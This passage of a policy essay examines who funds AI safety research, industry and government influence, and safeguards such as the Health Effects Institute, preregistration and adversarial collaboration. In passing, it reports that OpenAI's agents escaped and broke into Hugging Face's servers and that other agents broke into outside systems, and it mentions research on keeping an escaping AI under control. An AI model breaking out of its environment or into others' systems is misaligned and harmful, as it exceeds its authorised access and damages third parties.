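effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the funders' shares)

Ten equal funders would score ten. The donors in the table score about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, so the field is slowly becoming less dependent on one donor.

Much of the new money also depends on the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* values at up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients, but Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible surge in donations. If those donations arrive,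 budgets for AI risk research will rise and fall with the value of the companies being studied.

### Whether the money steers the questions

In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation made up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to see the growing value of technical safety research. It also said that the foundation might not suit some conservative policy groups, and that many of its best grantees wanted most of their money to come from elsewhere. The appeal might bring Coefficient Giving more business, since it advises other donors, but few dominant funders list their mistakes to attract partners.

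Since then Coefficient Giving has become more active in deciding which organisations exist. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff describe closing an open call for proposals to spend more time creating new grantees. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that most useful activities have no significant project working on them because few good applications arrive. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

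It also decides faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the employee who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Speed makes sense for people who think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but it leaves fewer chances to object that a project rests on a shared assumption.

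A sincere funder can shift a field in the same way as a company that practises industrial selection, by backing capable people whose methods it finds convincing. Coefficient Giving's rejections show some signs of this. A forum post from late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported that the funder rejected most proposals on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and act. The post called these decisions fallible but didn't accuse the funder of bias. A founder whose request for $1 million failed in 2026 was more critical, writing that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Rejected applicants often feel this way, but in most fields they can apply to other funders.

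A research organisation's finances can depend heavily on a few decisions. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to escape, had an income of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and drew on its reserves. The fall may be partly an accounting effect, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Each year's share would average about 12 times what it spent in 2024. An organisation that grows this fast on one donor's money would have trouble surviving a disagreement with that donor.

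METR, the evaluator that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, chose to get its funding from several foundations. This makes it less dependent on any one donor, but it still needs companies to let it test their unreleased models.

There is little evidence that donors' interests have changed any findings. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and ranks Anthropic first. But it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Those cuts would be odd if SaferAI were protecting an investment, but they don't show that the ranking is fair, because a biased rater could lower every company's score and still favour one. A better test would compare the findings of Coefficient Giving's grantees with those of other researchers on the same question, as Oostrom did with drug trials. Epoch AI would be a good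 place to start. It is getting $68 million over three years to track AI progress, and its measurements could support either an early or a late date for very powerful AI.

### The complaint about present harms

Researchers who study the harms of existing systems say money is moving away from them. In October 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members don't take money from big technology companies, published a survey of its members. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* reports that 72 percent of the AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work, and that 55 percent of respondents said their personal safety was getting worse. The coalition describes subpoenas, threats from companies and governments, and in some cases the threat of deportation.

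The coalition's announcement omits the number of respondents and the response rate, so it is hard to know how far to trust these percentages. According to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, the coalition drew on surveys, interviews and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries for the 2025 edition. That year, 60 percent said they struggled to get the information they needed. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show that access became worse.

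The coalition says that government grants for work on disinformation and discrimination are disappearing, and that foundations fear lawsuits or retaliation from the Trump administration if they replace that money. It also says that funders close to Silicon Valley, who care more about "far-flung existential harms", increasingly dominate the remaining funding.

Each part of the coalition's claim is plausible. Federal agencies cancelled thousands of grants in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years if it reaches $1 billion, but this doesn't show that one trend caused the other. The government cut those grants for its own reasons, and Moskovitz and Tuna might not have paid for research on criminal profiling even if they had never heard of AI risk. To show that one kind of research is displacing the other, the coalition would need examples of a funder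 or university that moved money from one to the other. A survey of its members can't provide them, because members see their own rejections and not the funders' budgets.

The coalition also exaggerates when it writes that funding is "flooding towards still-mythical AI sentience". Longview and the National Institutes of Health offer grants for that subject, but they are small compared with the sums going to AI risk research. Present and future harms overlap more than the complaint suggests. Epoch AI will use part of its new grant to study the economics of AI, and the coalition counts job losses among the neglected harms. The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme includes AI's effects on young people. The word "speculative" is also less accurate now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers.

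Coefficient Giving replies, in effect, that severe risks are still underfunded. It mainly compares them with climate change, which received about 20 times as much. That comparison is already out of date, because climate philanthropy at its 2023 level would be only about five to eight times as large if the donors in the table give $1.8 billion in 2026. Comparing budgets also can't settle whether the spending is enough, because the two sides mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent will think $1.8 billion absurdly low, and someone who puts it at one in a million will think it wasteful.

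An older form of the complaint is that warnings about extinction take attention from other problems. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress has so little time for technology that such a warning would crowd out everything else. RAND answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Three years later the record is mixed. Present harms still get political attention. In October 2026, during the loudest debate about catastrophe so far, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children. It is harder to say, without federal grants, whether research on present harms has kept pace.

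Both sides have a stake in the answer. The coalition wants funders to pay for critical research on AI's effects on society, and its survey appeared on a website that asks for donations. The donors who fund work on severe risks have committed their money and reputations to the opposite view. These interests don't make either side wrong. The coalition and evaluators of catastrophic risk both complain that developers keep too much hidden.

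### What governments ask for

Congress first questioned the quality of AI safety research in December 2023. The Biden administration had just chosen the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for careful measurement, to house a new AI Safety Institute. Leaders of the House Science Committee complained in a letter to NIST that the agency had not been open about its plans for research grants, including a partnership with RAND. They warned that safety research by outside groups often lacked evidence and peer review, and asked NIST to award grants by competition, according to Sumability's *Lawmakers Scrutinize NIST Over AI Safety Research Grants and Standards*.

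An official who expected the opposite result could reasonably make the same demands, since open competition and peer review are good rules for any grant. The committee also had reason to ask about RAND. Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biological risks. In April a RAND researcher had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He called it "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that its funders could not influence its analysis. Even a legislator who believed AI was dangerous could want someone else to check such work.

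The British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to work with companies on voluntary tests, examine foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

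A government may reasonably decide that one institute should study weapons and leave discrimination to others. The British change looks like this kind of decision, although bias researchers lost a possible source of support. The American instructions are more worrying because they give a testing body the job of defending the industry whose products it tests. An official there who finds a serious flaw in an American model might now give foreign regulators an argument that the office is supposed to resist.

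WIRED reported in March 2025 that, in a new agreement sent to the institute's outside partners, NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected and asked the partners to reduce "ideological bias". Bias in models is a proper subject for research, but the new phrase covers only one kind. Partners who wanted to stay in the programme had an obvious reason to rename the rest of their work, as NIH applicants did.

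Legislators have drafted conditions on funding for some research on present harms. A House committee's spending bill for 2026, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, would bar agencies from funding nonprofits that "pressure or recommend private companies to censor lawful and constitutionally protected speech". The Senate would have to agree before the clause could take effect. Like the 1996 rider on gun research, the clause is vague. A team that finds a network of fake videos and concludes that platforms should remove them has made a recommendation, and an official deciding on the team's next grant couldn't be sure whether the clause applied. The clause is also one-sided, since a group that urged platforms to restore lawful posts could still get money.

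### Who writes the White House's risk report

In September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of AI companies on the 29th, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that within days of meeting the executives, Trump created a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

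The Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it did not discuss new laws or rules but warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports.

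The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write the risk report. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names the first 13 members, whom Trump appointed in March. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Taylor (2026) notes in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that the only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives.

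The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would add more, so people who study AI risk could still join. The existing members know a lot about computing, and some run companies that must defend themselves against cyberattacks. But most would lose money if the report led to strict limits on advanced AI. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, and even the two energy executives could profit from selling power to data centres. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, said that its recommendations should ensure that America "leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence". That policy goal is hard to reconcile with a request to find out how dangerous the technology is.

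Critics of the UN's AI panel worried about its donors' ties to the industry. On this council, the industry's leaders are themselves members. Their membership doesn't prove that they will play down the danger, and one of the council's three topics is losing control of a model. But the topics leave out fraud, discrimination, job losses and harm to children, where the members' existing products are most exposed. Readers can judge the report better if the council publishes its evidence and lets members dissent. They can also check how the report treats incidents that outsiders have already investigated.

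### Subpoenas and election money

Companies can also pressure their critics through the courts. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. That October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for documents, including private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its opponents, and that Encode had chosen to involve itself by filing a brief in the case. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

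A company in a lawsuit may ask who is paying its opponent's allies, but OpenAI's demands for messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to Musk's claims against it. Knowing whether OpenAI sent similar demands to groups that supported its side would help in judging its motive. Whatever the motive, a small organisation has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and people may stop writing frankly to the organisation. Some researchers stayed out of Kempner's study of the 2003 attack on NIH grants because they too feared a subpoena. Most of OpenAI's targets were campaigners, but researchers work with such groups and will have noticed the demands.

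Both sides also pay for access to the people who write laws. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But according to a 2022 planning document, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, while also valuing a range of views. On the industry side, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip to Austin, where a dozen congressional aides met executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google and Nvidia, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A fellow who stays for a year probably has more influence than a company that hosts a short trip,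 but in either case aides will hear more about some research than about the rest.

The sums in elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to most AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen's investment firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It spent $8.2 million of that opposing one congressional candidate in New York. The candidate lost, but the winner has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and Conway reportedly regretted his donation.

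Groups on the other side were growing. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a California legislator known for his AI safety bills. Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is willing to outspend its opponents, although the recent payments they list add up to much less than Leading the Future's total.

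None of this money pays for research, but it affects how people receive research findings. Anthropic publishes some of the best-known evidence about dangerous behaviour in AI models and also backs a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. That backing doesn't make its findings less accurate, but it gives voters who dislike those candidates a reason to distrust the findings, much as Trump supporters trusted Nature less after it endorsed his opponent. Researchers who share a funder with Anthropic or use the same terms may lose public trust too, even if they have never given money to a campaign.

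### When a warning suits a company

An AI company can profit from making its systems sound safer than they are, because this protects sales and weakens the case for regulation. It can also profit from exaggerating their dangers, since doing so makes them seem powerful and may lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals most.

When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in 2023 to require licences for advanced AI, people disagreed about who would gain. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could meet such a requirement, so it would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden exactly those companies and spare their smaller rivals. Who gains depends on the rule, since a test that applies only above a high level of computing power mostly affects the leaders, while a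 licence that everyone needs mostly affects newcomers. The suspicion that leading companies want regulation to protect their position fits some better than others. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

The AI industry's public position has shifted with the politics. The Intercept (2025) reported that by May 2025, AI executives who had recently asked for regulation were working with an administration whose House allies wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI joined the pledge. Companies may have changed their minds in response to new evidence, since several AI agents had broken into outside systems by then. The earlier turn towards deregulation is harder to explain by new evidence, because AI models did not become less capable between 2023 and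 2025.

A statement on its own is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that a company that sincerely fears its models and one that wants publicity would each issue a public warning 90 percent of the time. A listener then can't tell from a warning which kind of company issued it. But suppose the sincere company would stop training its best model 30 percent of the time, and the publicity seeker 5 percent. A pause is six times as likely from the sincere company, so a listener who started at 50 percent should now be about 86 percent sure that the fear is real. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September. How strong that evidence is depends on what the company gave up. A company loses a great deal if it pauses for a long time while competitors carry on, but it may lose nothing if it pauses briefly during a week of bad headlines.

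Other acts against a company's interests can also be evidence that it believes its own warnings. A company that does believe them should support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, and should give investors and legislators the same warnings. A company that is hiding a danger may have private research that contradicts its public claims, as the tobacco companies did. Comparing internal test results with public claims would reveal both concealment and exaggeration, but outsiders seldom see those results unless a court or an employee releases them.

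All of this is evidence about what a company believes, but a sincere company can still be wrong about its models. The most useful evidence about the models doesn't depend on the company's motives. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company, Hugging Face had its own servers and records, and METR could investigate what had happened. Results from a company's own laboratory, whether alarming or reassuring, deserve less weight until someone outside the company has reproduced them.

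## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Most research that threatens someone's interests can't be checked against outside records like Hugging Face's, so readers have to rely on rules about who chooses the researchers, who can see the data and who may publish. Medicine and environmental science have tried such rules for decades, with uneven results. AI research has adopted few of them.

### The Health Effects Institute

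In the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require research on the health effects of vehicle emissions, but either side could dismiss a study the other had paid for. In 1980 the head of the EPA and the car companies' chief executives agreed to create a separate body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), funded half by the EPA and half by the companies. Its founding chair was Archibald Cox, the first Watergate special prosecutor.

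The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a long-running example of arm's-length funding, in which funders do not choose the projects or control the results. Its then president, Daniel Greenbaum, explained the rules at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). Sponsors, scientists and environmental groups comment on HEI's five-year research plan, but the sponsors have no say after that. The EPA and the main industry sponsors approve the board members, and the board then appoints two scientific committees without asking either.

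One committee at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) selects studies by competition, and none of its members may work for the EPA or the main industry funders. A second committee, which has had no part in the study, examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes every report whatever the result, and its researchers can also publish in journals without HEI's permission. HEI takes no position on policy, because if it did, people would see its later studies as support for that position.

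These rules make industrial selection difficult, because a carmaker can't pick researchers whose methods suit it. They also prevent a sponsor from suppressing a result. They do less to protect the choice of questions, since a topic that neither the EPA nor the carmakers want to study may never get into the plan.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. In 1993 the researchers reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel, seemed to be the main cause. Two years later, an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found that death rates were 17 percent higher in its most polluted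 cities than in its least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these two studies to set its first limits on fine particles. The agency expected the limits to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, while industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions.

Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard School of Public Health's own account, *Prevailing winds* (2012), describes protesters in white lab coats outside Congress with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" An industry-backed group had hired them. Harvard refused because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. James Ware, then the acting dean, also admitted that nobody relished the thought of "a hostile group combing through your data".

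The critics had a reasonable case too. Taxpayers had paid for the study, the limits were expensive, and some scientists thought that smoking or inactivity might explain part of the difference in deaths.

In April 1997 Ware asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to reanalyse the data, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include the society's own study. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how HEI chose the team for the work. It appointed nine experts with no connection to either study, who invited research teams to apply, and 13 did. The experts checked whether the best-qualified teams had close ties to the original researchers, had helped write the EPA's review of the evidence, or had done research meant to support one side of the argument over the new limits. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

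In March 1998 all parties signed an agreement that let Krewski's team use all of the data in a secure computing facility but required it to return or dispose of its copies afterwards. The team presented its analysis plan for public comment that April. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the analysis.

Krewski's team first repeated the original calculations. They found that the risk of death in Steubenville was 1.28 times that in Portage, compared with 1.26 in the original paper. For the cancer society's study, they got 1.18, compared with the original 1.17. The team found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made little difference.

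The team then tried many other ways of analysing the data. The link between particles and deaths held in nearly all of them, though it sometimes weakened. In the Six Cities data, it weakened substantially when the team allowed for the general fall in particle levels during the study. In the cancer society's data, it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, or for sulphur dioxide. HEI's reviewers added that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

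Both sides could accept the arrangement because neither had chosen the analysts and both had commented on the questions before anyone knew the answers. Industry had little reason to object, since it had asked for an independent look at the raw data, and Harvard kept its promise to the participants.

Agreement on the procedure did not bring full agreement on the result. A columnist for Fox News wrote that whether air pollution causes early deaths would "remain controversial for the foreseeable future". John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst who later oversaw regulation at the White House, applauded the decision to use HEI but was still asking for public data 15 years later. While the reanalysis was under way, Congress passed a law requiring university scientists to release data from federally funded studies on request. In 2018 the EPA proposed restricting its use of studies whose data were not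 public, and a court threw out the final rule in 2021.

The reanalysis also took three years, and the EPA set its limits in the first year. The results came too late for that decision but were ready for the next review.

Later HEI studies have produced results that were awkward for each sponsor. Three of them, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, linked even low levels of fine particles to ill health. In another, nearly 90 older adults breathed ozone in a laboratory, and the researchers found few effects on the heart, which did not strengthen the case for stricter limits. Greenbaum chose these examples himself, and they are not a comparison like Oostrom's of sponsored and unsponsored drug trials, but they are better evidence of independence than a set of rules.

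Having two opposed sponsors probably matters as much as the committees. The tobacco companies' research committee of 1954 also acted as an intermediary between the companies and the scientists they paid, but all its money came from the companies.

### Whether its funding survives

HEI has kept its funding so far, but on worse terms, because less of the EPA's money now goes to its main air pollution programme. According to the Health Effects Institute's accounts (2025), EPA grants for that programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions held steady at about $5.3 million. Over the same period, EPA contracts for HEI's energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so the agency's total payments rose slightly. The energy programme studies people's exposure to pollution from oil and gas production. According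 to HEI Energy, its other sponsors include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million for its air pollution research over the five years to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal spending data. That averages $3 million a year, less than HEI received in 2024. The EPA can afford the award, since Congress gave it $8.82 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). But the administration has cancelled many research grants after awarding them, so HEI may not be paid through 2030. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and the shortfall was nearly as large the year before.

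If the EPA's share kept shrinking, industry would be paying for most of the air pollution research. The committees might still choose the same studies, but critics could dismiss HEI much more easily.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

METR and similar evaluators already do some of this work, but they can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A body like HEI would need guaranteed access that companies could not withdraw after a bad report. That access would have to include unreleased models and the company's own test results, with no hidden restrictions like those Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5. Under such restrictions, the researchers' findings might be accurate only for a weakened version of the model.

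European law offers a partial precedent. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers qualify for data from the largest online platforms, and the platforms must then supply it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law was written for social media and search engines, so it does not give researchers a general right to test AI models.

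Protecting trade secrets would require an agreement like the one of March 1998. Companies could insist on secure facilities and ask to have details removed if they would help a competitor or an attacker. Someone other than the company would have to decide those requests, and the report would have to mark each cut.

Finding a suitable second sponsor is harder. HEI worked because the EPA wanted to regulate the carmakers. The American government's AI testing centre has instructions to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies, so Washington and the AI companies, as joint sponsors, would often want the same answer. Several governments, or donors with differing views on AI risk, might provide a better balance. The funding should also be fixed for several years, by law or contract, so that an unwelcome report could not immediately affect the next payment.

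Company money would have a drawback even with good rules. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) found that research loses credibility with the public when industry helps pay for it, and they thought this was a bad sign for public-private partnerships. But excluding company money altogether would leave the work to donors and governments, which have interests of their own.

HEI spent almost $16 million in the year to June 2025. That is less than 1 percent of the $1.8 billion that the main AI safety donors expect to give in 2026, although testing AI models would need far more computing power. Speed would be a bigger obstacle, because developers now replace their leading models every few months and a three-year reanalysis would describe a product that nobody used any more. A similar body for AI would need permanent staff and a protocol that companies had accepted before the next model appeared.

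### Registering a study before the results

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's question and analysis before the results are known. This makes it harder to hide a failed study or to swap a disappointing outcome for a better one, as researchers did in 11 antidepressant trials.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published later. The US government opened its trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and researchers who used it had to name their main outcome in advance.

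Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed at around half.

Other things changed around 2000 as well. Ordinary treatment of heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to do better, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Trials may also have become more rigorous in ways unrelated to registration. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations by finding that trials with a company as co-sponsor were no more likely to be positive and that the share of trials comparing a drug with a placebo had not changed. But because registration arrived for all these trials at about the same time, nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes. Registration probably explains some of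 the fall, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting it with all 49 percentage points.

All the trials in that study received public money, so it also does not show whether registration reduces bias from company funding. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* looked at registered heart trials with published results. The new treatment did better than the alternative, or no worse, in 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55 percent) and seven of 28 others (25 percent). Companies may run more trials that only aim to show a drug is no worse, which would explain part of the gap. Registration also does not stop a company from testing its drug against a weak competitor.

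A register works only if people complete their entries. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, 36 percent of completed trials that began in 2007 posted their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, up from between 9 and 25 percent in earlier years. Among trials that posted results, the typical delay fell from 29 months for those begun in 2007 to ten months for those begun in 2020. The ten-month figure understates the delay, because slow trials from 2020 had not yet had time to report.

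*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should, though it accepts that preregistration can cause stress and make projects longer. Unlike heart trials, AI experiments are so cheap that a researcher can run one many times in private and then preregister the version that worked as if it were a prediction. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a template on which researchers must list the models they tried and how many versions of the prompt they tested. Researchers could still lie on the template, but there would be a record of what they claimed.

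A neater solution is to make a prediction about a model that nobody has built yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations each. Of the 154 results for each task, about eight would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. On 25 March 2026 they registered their final method and rules for which future models would count. They then applied the method to six models released later, treating the first as the real test. They could not have tried out the analysis on those models before registering it, because the models did not exist yet. This method suits outside researchers, but not a developer who can test a model for months before releasing it.

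*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting AI tests that includes whether the people who built a test published its design beforehand. All of these schemes are voluntary, and none would reveal how many tests an AI company has run but not disclosed. Revealing that number would require companies to register their safety tests with an outside body before running them, as drug companies do with the FDA.

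### The Cogitate test of two theories

Adversarial collaboration is meant to stop people from explaining away a result once they have seen it.

The study that provoked the "pseudoscience" letter of 2023 is one of the largest attempts at adversarial testing. It tested Tononi's integrated information theory against Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, which, according to Nautilus, links consciousness with the broadcast of information across large parts of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025) describes how both theorists and a group of neutral researchers registered the design, the rival predictions and how each possible outcome would be interpreted. The researchers then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time.

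Tononi's theory implied that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as a person saw the image. Dehaene's implied that the front of the brain would carry information about the image, with a burst of activity when it appeared and another when it vanished.

Each theory failed on a prediction its author had accepted. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the areas there did not stay synchronized. The front of the brain carried some information about what people saw, though less than Dehaene's theory suggested, and the second burst was mostly missing.

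Neither side gave up its theory after these results. Tononi's group acknowledged that the prediction about synchrony had failed, but it pointed to its two successful predictions and maintained that the results supported its central claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. Supporters of Dehaene's theory can answer that people may stop paying attention to an image before it vanishes, in which case there would be no reason to expect a second burst.

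The study therefore settled what happens in the brain under these conditions, but not what that means for the theories. The result is still useful, because anyone who defends either theory now has to explain a specific failure. But the study was slow. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran it, traces it to a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, seven years before publication. It also tested only two theories, while a commentary in PsyPost cites a count of more than 200.

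The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI risk in 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics to exchange arguments for weeks. Afterwards, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1 percent. The gap between the two groups narrowed when they considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes. Nobody could run an experiment to settle the question. Adversarial collaboration would be more useful for narrower questions that can be tested, such as whether a particular model tries to evade monitoring.

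### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common safeguard. Doctors in Kesselheim's experiment were much less willing to prescribe a drug when they learned that a company had funded the trial, but two other experiments found little or no effect. Disclosure also doesn't change the research itself. Nicholas Chartres, a public health researcher, argued at the National Academies workshop that disclosure is essential for identifying influence but does not protect the science from it.

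Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close gave each of them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Half of the second group had their incentive disclosed.

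| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made people more suspicious of the advice, so they discounted it by about $6 instead of $3. The extra discount of about $3 didn't offset the $4 that the advisers had added. People's guesses therefore ended up higher than if they had known nothing about the conflict, and they earned less money.

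Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, while others may have felt that disclosure made exaggerating morally acceptable, since they had warned the listener.

Unlike a tip about a jar of coins, a scientific paper can be checked by other researchers, and an author who exaggerates may lose a reputation built over years. The experiment therefore resembles a scientist advising a minister in private more than it does a published trial. Loewenstein and Sunita Sah later found, more encouragingly, that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it and gave less biased advice.

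That suggests disclosure works best before someone takes the money. AI journals and conferences could ask about company grants, shares, free computing credits and job offers. The UN's AI panel had the more basic problem of incomplete disclosures.

### Courts and spending laws

Researchers who lost federal grants in 2025 had some success in court. That June, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the NIH had cancelled hundreds of grants illegally and ordered it to restore them. In August, the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order to restore the grants. It reasoned that disputes over grant payments probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but usually can't order an agency to reinstate a project. A different five-to-four majority left in place the part of the ruling that struck down the NIH's guidance on forbidden topics.

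Researchers could therefore win the argument that a policy was illegal and still have to go to another court for their money. A laboratory that has already laid off its staff gains little from damages two years later. The University of California researchers, whose grants the Supreme Court left protected in November 2026, did better, partly because they argued that the government had punished them for their views. This argument works best when officials have written down their reasons. A scientist whose new application simply fails would find it much harder to make.

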